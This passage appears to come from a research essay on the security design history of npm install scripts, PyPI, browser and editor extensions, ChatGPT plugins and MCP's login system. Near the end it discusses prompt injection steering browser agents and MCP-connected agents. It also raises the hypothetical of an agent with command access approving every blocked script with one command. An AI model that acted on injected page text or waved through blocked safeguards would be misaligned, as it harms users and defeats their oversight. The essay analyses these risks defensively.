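None of the documents from 2016 discusses npm's eventual solution, which was to have developers approve scripts one package at a time. npm wrote about keeping or disabling the feature, and its critics wrote about logins and sandboxes. The written records don't show whether npm's staff considered an approval list and rejected it or never thought of it.

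### Rivals change first

Microsoft's GitHub bought npm in 2020. That year, version 2 of Yarn, a rival program that installs packages from the same registry, began blocking dependencies' install scripts by default. A 2021 proposal that npm do the same drew 369 thumbs-up, but npm rejected it as too disruptive, according to *Make install scripts opt-in* (Jamie Magee, 2026), the proposal that finally succeeded.

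npm's accepted text, *Make install scripts opt-in*, describes a common objection in 2021 that too many packages needed install scripts to compile parts of themselves. By 2026, most of the popular ones had switched to downloading a precompiled version for the user's operating system. Node had also made precompiled files easier to reuse by keeping their interface stable between versions.

This complicates the theory of lock-in. In Arthur's model, switching gets harder as more people join, but here it got easier while the registry was still growing, because package authors had found a better way to do the job. How much easier is uncertain, because the proposal calls the packages that still need scripts "a small minority" but lists up-to-date figures for the most downloaded packages as still missing.

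Other rivals also blocked the scripts before npm did. Bun and Deno, two newer JavaScript systems, blocked them from the time they first supported npm packages, although Bun exempted about 400 packages it trusted. As newcomers, they had few users to upset. But pnpm, another installer, already had many users when it began blocking the scripts by default in January 2025, eight months before Shai-Hulud. So npm's large user base and the lack of a disaster can't fully explain its delay.

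GitHub's advice had moved away from npm's default before npm 12 came out. Its *Defending against dependency supply chain attacks* recommended disabling automatic scripts as "the most effective defense" against such attacks. The opt-out that npm had offered in 2016 was also incomplete. In February 2026, GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* warned that a dependency fetched through Git could run code during installation even when the user had turned scripts off. GitHub released a setting to block such dependencies and urged people to use it, but left it off by default for backward compatibility.

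### What npm 12 blocks

Since npm 12, `npm install` has skipped dependencies' install scripts unless the project allows them. The same rule covers the compilation step that npm starts automatically when a package contains a certain build file, even if the package lists no scripts. Scripts in the developer's own project still run. npm 12 also refuses dependencies from Git repositories or from web addresses outside the registry unless the user allows them.

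A developer approves a package with `npm approve-scripts`, which records the decision in the project's configuration file, where colleagues can review it. npm runs the scripts of approved packages, silently skips those of denied packages, and skips those of unreviewed packages with a warning. A team can choose a stricter setting that stops the whole installation if a script is unreviewed.

Approval normally covers one exact version. If a developer approves version 0.20.0 of esbuild, a tool for bundling code, and the project later moves to 0.20.1, esbuild goes back on the list for review. npm rejected approvals such as "any version below 2.0" because they would cover releases that nobody had seen. Denials cover every version, so that a refused package can't regain permission through an update.

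The designers also had to decide how to identify a package. npm lets a project install one package under another's name, and the registry doesn't check that the name inside a package file matches the name it was published under. An attacker could use either of these to pass off a malicious package as an approved one. npm therefore identifies a package by the source it recorded when it chose the download.

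Some commenters wanted to go further. One asked why npm should keep install scripts at all, and Leo Balter replied that a few legitimate packages, including ones for graphics and databases, still needed them. Another commenter pointed out that an approved script can download a program from a fixed web address, and that the program's owner can replace it at any time without changing the package. Approving package versions does not solve this problem. Magee had argued that approving each script file separately would require so many reviews that people would click through them.

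According to Poireault's *GitHub to Update npm to Thwart Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026), Paul McCarty, a researcher who studies malicious packages, argued on his website that developers faced with the new warnings mainly want the build to work, so many will approve whatever npm has blocked. An agent with permission to run commands could do the same, since one command approves every pending package. The text of npm's proposal doesn't mention AI agents, either as a reason for the change or as a threat to it.

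### Why GitHub reversed the default

Zach Steindler, an engineer at GitHub, attributed the decision to the volume and pace of attacks. He told CSO Online's *GitHub finally pulls the plug on automatic install script execution for npm* (2026) that security and usability research had shown that most people use a safe option only if it is the default. Bruant had made the same argument ten years earlier. Steindler also said that the community's view of when a disruptive change is acceptable shifts over time, and that it was clear from conversations with users that the time had come.

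npm gave further reasons in the proposal. Install scripts can attack a machine that never runs the package itself, such as a server that only assembles a website. They also leave no time to correct a mistake. Someone who mistypes a package's name runs the wrong package's script at once, whereas its ordinary code would do nothing until a program loaded it. These points answer the old objection that developers are going to run the code anyway, but they were as true in 2016 as in 2026. The proposal's newer arguments were the attacks, the switch to ready-made files and the fact that npm was "the last holdout" among the major JavaScript package managers.

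The proposal's list of attacks is not fully reliable. It attributes the September 2025 hijacking of chalk, debug and 17 other packages to install scripts, but Filippo Valsorda's *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* gives phishing as the only cause. The survey does list scripts as a contributing factor in Shai-Hulud. That attack by itself supports changing the default, but npm 12 would not have made every theft on the list harder.

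Outside analysts offered other explanations. Sonu Kapoor, who maintains a security tool, blamed the delay on compatibility. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research agreed that the default had "acquired a constituency" of tools built around it, but thought the deeper cause was legal. In his view, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act and investor disclosure rules had moved the cost of supply-chain failures onto companies, which made a documented unsafe default indefensible. Anderson's theory predicts that such a shift would bring change. But Gogia was speculating about GitHub's motives, and neither Steindler's published answers nor the proposal mentions liability. A company might well leave such a reason out of a public document, so its absence is only weak evidence against his explanation.

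The dates also don't show when GitHub decided to make the change. Magee opened the proposal on May 14, 2026, and npm accepted it on June 8, which looks quick after ten years. But npm acknowledges that it sometimes develops a feature first and writes the proposal afterward, and Magee had a working version of the first stage ready within a day. The discussion shows how people justified and refined the change, but GitHub may have decided to make it earlier, in unpublished conversations.

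### PyPI's slower agreement

PyPI began as a catalog of Python code, and in its early years many of the files stayed on their authors' own websites. Richard Jones proposed it in 2002 to give programmers one place to find existing code. He did so in a Python Enhancement Proposal (PEP), a document that Python's developers use to discuss changes, and PyPI went online in 2003.

Installing a Python package could also run its author's code, because the installation file was a program. In 2012 Daniel Holth proposed the wheel, a ready-built format that pip, Python's standard installer, can unpack without running anything from the package. The wheel was mainly meant to make installation simpler and more reliable, but like npm's ready-made files, it also reduced the need for a dangerous feature, running package code during installation. The danger remained when no suitable wheel existed, because pip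 could then build the package from source and run its code.

Researchers had warned about package managers before npm existed. In 2008 Justin Cappos and colleagues at the University of Arizona published *A Look in the Mirror*, a study of ten popular package managers, mostly for Linux. They found that all ten were vulnerable to an attacker who controlled a mirror, a server that holds copies of packages for download. In one attack, the mirror keeps offering an old version with a known flaw, and the user's computer accepts it because its signature is genuine. The researchers then used false credentials to obtain official mirrors from all five operating-system projects they tried.

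Cappos later helped write PEP 458, a 2013 proposal for PyPI to sign a record of its current packages so that pip could detect an altered or outdated copy. PEP 458 cites a January 2013 break-in at the Python project's wiki that did not affect PyPI. Python's developers accepted the proposal in 2020, but PyPI still hadn't put it into operation by 2025. A companion proposal, PEP 480, which would let package authors sign their own work, was also still a draft in 2025.

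PEP 458 addresses a different danger from the one Saccone described. His worm publishes through a real author's account, so a registry using PEP 458 would sign the infected package like any other. npm's staff understood the problem he raised but decided against changing the default. A shortage of paid labor is a likely reason that Python's developers took years to build PEP 458 even though they agreed with it. The Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit that runs PyPI, used funding from Amazon Web Services to hire the registry's first dedicated safety and security engineer in 2023, twenty years after PyPI went online.

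## Design records of browser and editor extensions

Unlike npm's founder, the Google engineers who designed Chrome's extension system in 2009 could learn from an earlier system's problems. Firefox had supported extensions for years, and Chrome did not yet have any that a design change could break. Microsoft had even more to study when it opened Visual Studio Code to extensions in 2015, yet it gave those extensions powers much like the ones Firefox had given its own.

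### Firefox's open add-ons

Mozilla's early browser extensions, called add-ons, had all the powers of the person using the browser, including reading or changing any of the user's files and starting other programs. In *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities*, Barth, Saxena and Boodman (2010) found that 88% of 25 popular add-ons needed less power than they had. They worried mainly about bugs in add-ons by well-meaning developers, because a malicious website could exploit a bug to gain all the add-on's powers. About one in three Firefox users ran at least one add-on.

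Mozilla doesn't seem to have chosen its permissive add-on model at any particular moment. Mozilla had written much of Firefox in JavaScript, and add-ons used the same building blocks as the browser. According to Mozilla's *The Future of Developing Firefox Add-ons* (2015), the model "arose naturally from these technologies". Mozilla wrote that years later, while explaining why it wanted to abandon the model, so it is weak evidence of what the engineers thought at the start. The model also let add-ons change almost anything about the browser, and some people used Firefox for that reason.

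### How Chrome divided an extension

Chromium's *Extensions Manifesto*, an undated design document from the open-source project behind Chrome, was stricter. It said extensions should get only the privileges they needed, run in processes with no access to the computer's files, and update themselves silently. The project also wanted to be able to disable a harmful extension on every computer at once.

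In the Chromium Blog post *Security in Depth* (2009), Adam Barth, who had worked on the Firefox study, described two threats, malicious extensions and "benign-but-buggy" ones. Google built most of its technical defenses to address the buggy ones.

An extension that shows a definition when the user double-clicks a word illustrates how the defenses work. Its developer first requests permission in the manifest to access a single dictionary site. Under the original plan, the user had to accept all the permissions an extension requested or do without it.

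The developer then splits the code in two. A content script runs in the web page and can do little besides detect the double-click. The core, which Google called the background page, holds the permissions and has no direct contact with web pages. When the user double-clicks a word, the content script sends it to the core, which fetches the definition for the content script to display. If a malicious page takes over the content script, the attacker still doesn't have the core's permissions.

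Chrome also makes the content script hard to take over through a feature called isolated worlds, which Boodman (2010) describes in *Academic paper on Chromium extensions*. The page's own code and the content script can both see and change what is on the page, but neither can reach the other's variables or functions. Boodman's other favorite feature was the use of a cryptographic public key as the extension's identity. The developer signs the extension with the matching private key, so nobody can pass off a copy under the same identity.

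Google's design gave users less protection against malicious extensions. An extension that records passwords may be stealing them, but Barth pointed out that some honest extensions record them too. Google therefore relied on its gallery, where it could remove malicious extensions and expected them to earn bad reputations and attract few users. It accepted that people might install extensions from elsewhere, reasoning that an attacker who could persuade them to do that could also persuade them to run a malicious program.

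This reasoning depended on a good reputation remaining a reliable guide. But silent updates could change a trusted extension without its users noticing. *Extensions Manifesto* called for a new prompt only if an update needed more privileges, so someone who took over an extension with broad permissions could use them all without further warning. The designers had a good reason for silent updates, which deliver security fixes to people who would never install them by hand.

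### What testing found

*An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (Carlini, Felt and Wagner, 2012) tested the design on 100 extensions: the 50 most popular in Chrome's official directory and 50 picked at random. The Berkeley researchers fed the extensions malicious data, read their source code and built attacks to confirm each flaw. They found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 extensions, and in 27 of those an attacker could take over the core.

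Isolated worlds worked very well, and only three of the 100 extensions had a vulnerable content script. Google also required developers to split each extension into a content script and a core, but this mattered less because attackers could rarely get far enough for it to help. The researchers therefore asked what would happen if isolated worlds failed. Among 61 extensions with sound content scripts, 23 had a core that let the content script use at least some of the core's privileges, and in four of those the script could use every permission. AdBlock's core, for example, let the content script name a function for it to run, so an attacker who controlled the script could name one that runs arbitrary code.

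Permissions considerably limited the damage from flaws in extension cores, any of which would otherwise have exposed all of the browser's privileges. Of the 27 extensions with vulnerable cores, 12 exposed the user's data on all websites, eight exposed private data such as browsing history or the contents of a few important sites, and seven exposed little or nothing.

Most of the serious flaws came from the network, which the split did not guard against. Of the 50 vulnerabilities in cores, 44 involved code or data that the extension had fetched over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the same public Wi-Fi could alter it. Google's own dictionary extension, which worked much like the imaginary one above, fetched definitions this way and inserted them into one of its core pages as HTML. An attacker could add a script to a definition, and it would run with the extension's permissions.

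Developers could have avoided many of these flaws by following two simple practices, one of which was to use encrypted connections when available. Because 31 of the extensions had a vulnerability that came from ignoring these practices, Carlini and colleagues concluded that safeguards should be mandatory. They calculated that banning both scripts loaded over unencrypted connections and scripts written directly into HTML pages would have prevented 47 of the 50 core vulnerabilities. Banning scripts in HTML pages would have broken 79% of the extensions, but the researchers thought that all of them could be repaired without major changes.

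Google adopted some of these bans in Chrome 18, partly because of the study, but at first applied them only to extensions that used new features. Existing extensions kept working unchanged until their developers wanted those features. npm could have tried something similar with install scripts, for instance by blocking them only in newly published packages.

The study deliberately left out malicious extensions, so its good results for isolated worlds and permissions apply only to mistakes by honest developers.

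### Mozilla starts again

Mozilla first offered a safer system, the Add-on SDK, as an option. It divided an add-on into modules with separate privileges, but developers had little reason to rewrite a working add-on so that it could do less. *Sentinel* (Onarlioglu, Buyukkayhan and colleagues, 2015) cited studies showing that many Firefox extensions had more privileges than they needed, and said that users had few ways to protect themselves from malicious ones.

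In August 2015 Mozilla announced that it would replace Firefox's old add-on system with WebExtensions, an interface largely compatible with Chrome's. It expected to retire the old add-ons within 12 to 18 months and admitted that many of them "cannot possibly be built" with the new tools as they stood. It would also require every add-on to carry Mozilla's signature, because some developers had found ways around its blocklist.

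Mozilla gave spyware as one reason for abandoning its old add-on system, but wrote more about the trouble add-ons caused its engineers. Some add-ons altered Firefox's code by searching for patterns in its text, so reformatting a function could break them. Broken add-ons sometimes delayed work on the browser. Mozilla also wanted to run web pages in separate processes, as Chrome already did, and the workaround that kept old add-ons running was slow and unreliable. A 2020 account on dotat.at similarly describes a growing burden that Mozilla tried to bear for years before giving up the system.

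This supports Anderson's theory that owners act when losses fall on them. Researchers had documented the danger to users by 2010, but Mozilla acted later, when the design was holding back its own product. After that decision, Brinkmann (2016) reported in *Firefox Cross-Extension vulnerability discovered* that nine of the ten most popular add-ons had flaws that let a malicious add-on use their powers. Mozilla's Nick Nguyen conceded that the design left Firefox open to such attacks and promised to start sandboxing extensions later that year, according to CMSWire's *Firefox Extensions Are Malware Magnets*.

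Mozilla's announcement drew 471 comments, many of them angry. Several users said they would leave if they lost their favorite add-ons, and a government contractor wrote that the company couldn't legally give its add-ons to Mozilla for signing. Developers who already had a Chrome version were better off. Hoffman-Andrews (2015) suggested in *Mozilla moving to new WebExtensions API* that HTTPS Everywhere, an extension that makes websites use encrypted connections, be rebuilt from its Chromium code rather than its Firefox code, though one of its features would probably need new functions from Mozilla. Firefox dropped the old add-ons in November 2017, and some users were still upset three years later.

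### The Manifest V3 dispute

In late 2018, Google proposed Manifest V3, a major overhaul of Chrome's rules for extensions. An extension's core had been able to run for as long as the browser was open. The new rules made it a service worker, which the browser can shut down when the worker is idle. Google expected this to save memory. Google also banned extensions from running code downloaded after installation, so that its reviewers could see everything an extension might run.

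A third change, which affected ad blockers, caused more anger than either of these. Ad blockers had relied on an interface called webRequest, through which the browser notified the extension each time a page requested something, such as an image, and waited for it to allow or cancel the request. Under Manifest V3, most extensions have to give the browser a list of rules in advance, and the browser does the blocking. Google argued that this was faster, and also more private because an ad blocker no longer needed access to every address its user visited.

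Raymond Hill, who develops the ad blocker uBlock Origin, objected that a list of rules couldn't replace decision-making code. Google's first draft also limited the list to 30,000 rules, fewer than some popular blocking lists contained, though it later raised the limit. Hill rejected the suggestion that extensions' powers were a security flaw. In remarks published by The Register (2019), he said that "extensions are opt-in" and that Chrome showed users what an extension could do before they installed it. That defense depends on how carefully users read the prompts.

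The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that makes a tracker blocker, argued that the change would do little to stop malicious extensions. Most malicious extensions are designed to read people's data rather than block requests, and Manifest V3 still let extensions observe requests and read pages. Critics also pointed out that Google makes most of its money from advertising. *Extensions Manifesto* had listed Adblock among the extensions the Chrome project originally hoped to support.

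Google kept the blocking form of webRequest for businesses that manage their employees' browsers. The exception makes some sense, because an administrator chooses those extensions. But it also weakens the argument that the interface was too dangerous to keep, since Google could have let individual users make the same choice after a strong warning.

Chrome began supporting Manifest V3 in January 2021. Google postponed the end of Manifest V2 more than once. It started disabling older extensions in 2024 and ended the last exemption, which was for businesses, in mid-2025. Including the work before 2021, the process took more than six years.

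Manifest V3's ban on downloaded code probably makes malicious behavior harder to hide from reviewers. It doesn't stop an attacker from publishing a malicious update through a real developer's account, as happened to Cyberhaven's Manifest V3 extension in December 2024. One case can't show whether malicious extensions became rarer. Even counts from before and after the change would be hard to interpret, because Google phased in the rules over several years, which gave attackers time to adapt.

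### Visual Studio Code's choice

Microsoft's *Our Approach to Extensibility*, an early guide for developers, explains why Visual Studio Code runs extensions in a separate process. Microsoft wanted to prevent badly written extensions from slowing down the editor or stopping someone from saving a file. It also kept extensions from accessing the internal structure of the editor's window, because changes to the interface could then break them, a problem Mozilla had with its add-ons.

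The separate process resembles Chrome's design but had no sandbox. It was an ordinary Node.js program, and Microsoft presented access to Node's functions as a benefit for extension authors. The guide doesn't discuss malicious extensions. Microsoft's current documentation, *Extension Host*, still describes the separate process as a way to protect stability and performance.

In June 2018 a user, PowerWeb5 (2018), asked Microsoft in *Extension Permissions, Security Sandboxing & Update Management Proposal* to give its editor's extensions permissions and sandboxing like Chrome's. The user suggested, for example, that a formatting extension shouldn't be able to delete folders or connect to the internet, and wrote a month later that none of the editor's developers had replied. In 2019 another user pointed out that an extension's next update could read the keys a developer uses to access servers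 and send them to a stranger. The request was still open in January 2025.

Users in the discussion also explained that the job was hard because permissions mean little without a sandbox to enforce them, and many editor extensions depend on outside programs written in other languages. One commenter called it "a VERY large undertaking" that would involve moving every existing extension to the new system. Microsoft could have avoided that migration by adding permissions in 2015, when few extensions existed. Even then, an extension that runs a compiler would have needed permission to start other programs, which can easily amount to full access.

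Microsoft's roadmap for 2021/22 included a plan to "explore signed and sandboxed extensions". By May 2024, Microsoft had marked some of the signing work as under way in its *Roadmap* but still listed sandboxing as something to explore, with no sign that work had started. According to a news report reposted by vtqhtr413 as *Microsoft Visual Studio Code flaw lets extensions steal passwords*, when the security company Cycode showed that a malicious extension could steal other extensions' login tokens, Microsoft decided not to fix the problem because it didn't expect extensions to be sandboxed.

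Microsoft has instead tried to keep malicious extensions out of its store, much as Google did in 2009. Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025) describes malware scans, test runs in a sandbox and forced removal from users' machines. Its list of possible future investments includes better warnings and publisher signatures, but not sandboxing on the user's computer. According to Visual Studio Code's documentation, when Microsoft added a prompt asking users whether they trust an extension's publisher, it automatically trusted the publishers of all extensions they had already installed. This spared users many prompts, but it also left existing extensions outside the new check.

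In June 2026, after worms spread through editor extensions, Microsoft began delaying automatic extension updates by two hours so that someone might catch a malicious version first. Trusted publishers such as Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI were exempt, which InfoQ (2026) called "a strange carve-out". Attackers have the most to gain from extensions with many users. The delay also helps only if someone notices the problem within two hours.

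Some of Microsoft's developers see the user's decision to trust a project as the main protection. In early 2026, attackers were hiding commands in the configuration files of code projects. Daniel Imms, who works on VS Code, described this as a case of users trusting untrusted code, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026). VS Code prompts users to decide whether they trust a project before running its code. npm took a similar position in 2016, but without such a prompt.

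Microsoft moved faster on agents. The editor's February 2026 release let users approve all of an agent's actions in advance and also sandbox the commands it runs, according to GitHub (2026). A later version added a sandbox for local MCP servers on macOS and Linux, according to NTCompatible's *Visual Studio Code 1.112 brings agent permissions and integrated browser debugging improvements*. These features were new, so few users depended on the old behavior. But extensions still run outside those sandboxes. By June, users could install extensions that supply the language model itself, according to GitHub (2026), so a malicious extension could control what an agent tries to do as well as act on its own.

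### Whether early design spared Chrome a late repair

Chrome's extensions used a limited set of functions that Google had chosen, so Google could change the browser's internals without breaking them and avoided the kind of repair that Mozilla had to make. Google could also tighten the rules in stages, as it did in 2012. Other browsers moved toward Chrome's design. Safari adopted the same platform, and Mozilla wanted compatibility partly because many Firefox extension developers already maintained versions for other browsers. In Arthur's terms, Chrome's design attracted more users because it was already widely used, and it happened to be the safer design.

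Google still had to make a late and painful change in Manifest V3. The 2009 design protected against developers' honest mistakes but relied mostly on the gallery to keep out malicious extensions. Barth had described that danger clearly, but Google had no good technical way to distinguish a password thief from a password manager, and it still doesn't. The change took much longer than Mozilla's, which went from announcement to enforcement in a little over two years. Chrome's larger installed base may explain some of the difference, as the lock-in theory would predict, but so may Google's decisions to postpone the deadline while it added missing functions.

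Chrome's success is hard to attribute to good timing alone. Microsoft could read about Firefox's problems and Chrome's solution before Visual Studio Code had any extensions, and it still gave extensions full access. One reason may be that editor extensions need to run other programs. Chrome's makers also had a stronger reason to worry about hostile input, because a browser constantly opens pages written by strangers. Editors now also take in text from strangers when an agent reads web pages and bug reports for its user.

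### Agents in logged-in browsers

In 2025 AI companies began to release agents that act in the user's own browser. Anthropic started testing an extension called Claude for Chrome in August, and OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October. Such an agent can click and type in tabs where the user is already logged in, so the website usually treats its actions as the user's. Chrome extensions were already widely used. *Browser Extension (In)Security* (Fass, 2026) reports that by 2026 Chrome had about 250,000 extensions of all kinds, with almost 2 billion active users.

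Chrome's permissions don't suit a general-purpose agent well. An extension that checks Gmail needs access to only one site, and in Barth's example, an attacker who takes over the extension can't reach the user's bank. An agent might have to read an email, compare prices and then pay a bill, so its maker can't list in advance the sites it will need. The simplest choice is to request access to every site. Anthropic partly restored the narrower limits by letting users grant access one site at a time and asking for confirmation before risky actions such as purchases.

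Isolated worlds still keep a page's code away from the extension's variables, but the agent has to read the page's text to do its work, which exposes it to prompt injection. Similarly, 20 of the 50 core vulnerabilities that the Berkeley researchers found in 2012 arose because an extension inserted untrusted data into a page as HTML, which allowed scripts hidden in the data to run. Chrome could prevent this by refusing to run scripts inside HTML, because a browser can distinguish scripts from ordinary text, but a language model can't distinguish instructions from information as reliably.

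Splitting the extension into a content script and a core doesn't solve this problem either. If the content script sends a page's text to the core, and the core passes it to a model and carries out whatever action the model chooses, an attacker who writes the page can influence the core without breaking into the content script. In 2012, letting web content steer the core this way was a developer's mistake, but an agent that follows a link or fills in a form has to let the page influence what it does next.

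## Design records of agent connectors and skills

In March 2023, OpenAI became the first company to connect a widely used chatbot to outside services, such as a travel site, when it launched ChatGPT plugins. It reviewed each plugin before listing it, and closed the plugins after about a year. Anthropic released MCP twenty months after the plugin launch with no review process or login system, and MCP became the industry standard. The people involved attributed the different outcomes to factors other than OpenAI's early safety rules.

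### Why ChatGPT plugins are a weak test

To offer a ChatGPT plugin, a developer had to get access from OpenAI, build the plugin, submit it for review and perhaps revise it, according to Dart's *How to make a great ChatGPT plugin*, a guide from a company with early access. The rules were looser during testing, when a plugin on the developer's own machine could run without a login.

Developers built thousands of plugins anyway, including some for Expedia, Instacart and Kayak, Gizmodo reported. But the plugins had too few users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said they lacked "product market fit" in an interview that OpenAI later asked the publisher to take down. In *ChatGPT plugins don't have PMF*, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he used OpenAI's own browsing and coding tools every day but hadn't stuck with any plugin from an outside developer. He quoted Matt Rickard's explanation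 that people who know what they want can often get it faster on a website, while people who don't know find it hard to steer the model by chatting.

OpenAI removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen in November 2023. It blocked new conversations with them on March 19, 2024, and ended the existing ones on April 9, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on its forum. The company said users and developers had taken to GPTs, its customizable versions of ChatGPT.

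Neither Altman nor Willison blamed the review process. Review mostly burdens developers, who were plentiful, though it may have kept out a few plugins that users would have liked. Plugins also worked only in ChatGPT, while an MCP server works in any application that follows the standard. Nick Cooper, an OpenAI engineer who helps steer MCP, said in GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* that every platform had tried something similar and that these attempts "just didn't get much traction". A fair test of the effect of safety rules would need two plugin stores that differed only in those rules.

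OpenAI has since revived the name "plugins" with stricter rules. Its current plugins combine skills, MCP servers and an optional interface, according to its developer documentation. Publishers have to verify their identity, and OpenAI's *Authentication* advises requiring users to log in to any server that exposes customer data or allows changes. OpenAI apparently doesn't think review caused the first version to fail.

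### How MCP began

David Soria Parra joined Anthropic in the spring of 2024 and worked on internal tools. He was tired of copying text back and forth between Claude Desktop, the company's chat application, and his code editor. In Stack Overflow's *No need for Ctrl+C when you have MCP*, he recalled that his first idea was "Claude Connect", a small program that would run alongside Claude Desktop and link it to other sources. After talking to a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers, he decided that the problem needed a protocol, a shared set of rules that any application could follow.

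Connecting each of five AI applications to ten systems takes fifty separate integrations. A shared protocol reduces this to fifteen implementations, one for each application and system. Soria Parra knew this approach from the Language Server Protocol, which lets code editors share support for programming languages.

The two started work around July 2024. In Latent Space's *The Creators of Model Context Protocol* (2025), they described the origin as "us two guys in a room riffing" and said it wasn't part of a big strategy. About a month before the November release, Anthropic's staff tried the protocol at an internal hackathon, where someone built a server that controlled a 3D printer.

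One of the designers' favorite early servers gave Claude access to the files on a user's computer. It grew out of the same frustration as the protocol, and one designer had wanted it for a game he was writing as a hobby. Access to the user's machine was therefore a goal from the start, whereas Mozilla's add-ons seem to have got their powers from the way Firefox was built.

Like npm, MCP began as a programmer's way to avoid a tedious task. But when npm's registry had no logins, it had only four or five users, and its creator, Schlueter, had no company promoting it as a standard. Anthropic introduced MCP as a universal standard for connecting AI applications to other systems, so it had little reason to expect MCP to stay small.

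### Why login came later

The first published version of MCP had no login system. Soon after the release, a user raised the gap in *Authentication*, a discussion on the project's GitHub page. Someone who appears to be a maintainer replied that the team had thought about the problem a bit, but "definitely not enough to bake something into the spec yet". The designers therefore knew about the gap when they released MCP. The reply is better evidence of what they knew than their later interviews, because it was written at the time.

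Soria Parra later explained, reasonably, that login doesn't matter much for a local server, since a program on the user's computer already has the user's full access. He also told Stack Overflow that the very first iteration was local only, but he may have meant an early prototype. The Model Context Protocol project's March 2025 changelog lists a replacement for an older way of connecting over HTTP, the web's basic protocol, so the published version could already work across a network. Anyone who put a server online before March had to protect it some other way. One participant in the GitHub discussion built a proxy, a separate program that checked users before passing on their requests.

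The designers gave Latent Space another reason in April 2025. They said a protocol's designers have to be extremely conservative because they can't undo a mistake without breaking the software that depends on it. They preferred to start with little and add features when people ran into practical problems. They were using the theory of lock-in to argue for leaving things out. This is a sensible argument against rushing into the wrong login system, but people also build servers on a protocol without a login, and those servers later need changing too.

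They were also aware of supply-chain attacks. In the same interview, one designer raised the question of how users could tell which servers were safe, and said they didn't have an answer yet, although it was "very much top of mind". They compared the problem to the one facing npm and PyPI, and doubted that Apple's method of reviewing every app would work in an open-source ecosystem.

MCP gained a login system after four months, while npm took more than ten years to change its install scripts. Commercial demand probably explains much of the difference. GitHub credits login with making remote servers practical for businesses, which had found local servers awkward to install and manage. Login therefore brought MCP new users, whereas blocking install scripts made npm less convenient for many of the users it already had. This fits the theory of rational deferral, in which developers add protection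 as use grows.

Outside specialists did much of the later work. Den Delimarsky, then at Microsoft, joined MCP through his knowledge of security and authorization, according to the podcast Talk Python. By July 2026 he was one of its lead maintainers.

### What each login change prevents

The March 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) introduced an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1, a widely used system for granting one program access to another. The user logs in through a login service, which gives the AI application a token to send with each request. No one can use the server without a token, and the user doesn't have to give the AI application a password. But Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) made the framework optional.

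The same version let servers label their tools as read-only or destructive, which can help a host decide when to ask the user for confirmation. The server's author writes these labels, so they are only as reliable as the author.

Under the March rules, an MCP server could have to log users in and issue tokens, which is a lot to ask of someone writing a small connector. In the GitHub discussion, one participant had already proposed treating the server only as a provider of data, and the identity company Auth0 had agreed. The June 2025 version took this approach and moved login and token issuing to a separate service, as the OAuth specialist Aaron Parecki (2025) summarized.

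The June changelog, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025), also lists a rule to "prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens". Suppose a developer connects an agent to the company's invoice server and a stranger's calendar server, and both accept tokens from the same login service. If a token issued for the calendar server also works on the invoice server, the calendar server's owner can use it to read the invoices. The new rule requires the AI application to name the server it wants a token for. The login service can then write that name into the token, and the invoice server can refuse a token issued for the calendar server. According to the detailed rules in Model Context Protocol (2025), the application must send the name whether or not the login service supports it. If the service ignores the name, the token is no safer than before.

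The November 2025 version dealt with how an application identifies itself. OAuth mostly assumes a prior relationship between the two sides, Soria Parra said, but MCP is meant to let any application connect to any server. Under an older method, Dynamic Client Registration, an unfamiliar application registers on the spot and supplies its own details. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) for that version recommended identifying the application by a web address where its maker publishes those details. The login service can look them up there, which makes it harder for one program to impersonate another.

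The November update also added step-by-step consent. An agent can start with permission to read invoices and ask for permission to change them only if a task requires it, so someone who steals the first token can't use it to change anything. This partly addresses the problem of applications requesting every permission at once. The changelog also clarified that servers must reject web requests with an invalid origin, which helps stop a website open in the user's browser from sending commands to a server on the user's machine.

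The July 2026 login changes concerned applications that use several login services. During login, the service gives the application a temporary code to exchange for a token. An application that loses track of which service issued the code may send it to a malicious one. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) therefore requires applications to check the issuer's name, if the reply includes it, before exchanging the code. Login services "should" include the name but don't have to. Applications must also keep each service's credentials separate and never use them with another service.

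Developers adopt these rules gradually. Stack Overflow's January 2026 guide, *Is that allowed*, described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November version.

All these changes control who can connect to a server and with which token. They do little to stop an agent with a valid token from following an instruction hidden in a customer's address. Soria Parra acknowledged that MCP makes prompt injection worse by bringing more outside text to the model, but he considered much of the problem inherent in language models. He said working groups were considering stricter rules for sensitive data. For example, an application handling health records might be barred from connecting to any other server, to prevent the records from leaking.

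One July change unrelated to login may help more by making it easier for a server to pause mid-task and ask the user a question. In the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase said that Supabase's tools could now ask for confirmation before running a query that would delete data. This protects the user only if the host shows the question to a person and doesn't let software answer it.

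### Breaking things with notice

The July version also removed sessions, which let a server remember an application between requests, so many developers had to rebuild their servers. The maintainers called this version the largest revision since the launch, according to PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that developers were by then downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month.

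The large installed base evidently didn't prevent a disruptive change. Soria Parra had explained in March that companies such as Google and Microsoft found the old connections hard to run across many machines. The companies that had this problem also helped write the standard, so the change fits Anderson's theory fairly well. The maintainers phased out the older registration method more gradually. They deprecated it, meaning that they advised against new use and planned to remove it, but they left it working because removing it at once could have locked people out of services that didn't yet support the replacement.

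MCP also got its first formal deprecation policy in July. A feature is now active, deprecated or removed, and at least twelve months must pass between deprecation and removal. Sampling, which lets a server request text from the host's model, was one of the first features on the maintainers' public list of deprecated features. In April 2025, one of MCP's designers had said that "all I want" was for more applications to support sampling.

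The policy lets maintainers tighten a rule without surprising the people who rely on it, much as Collingridge recommended. It came twenty months after the launch. The drawback is that a weak feature normally stays available for at least a year after the maintainers decide against it.

### The dispute over local servers

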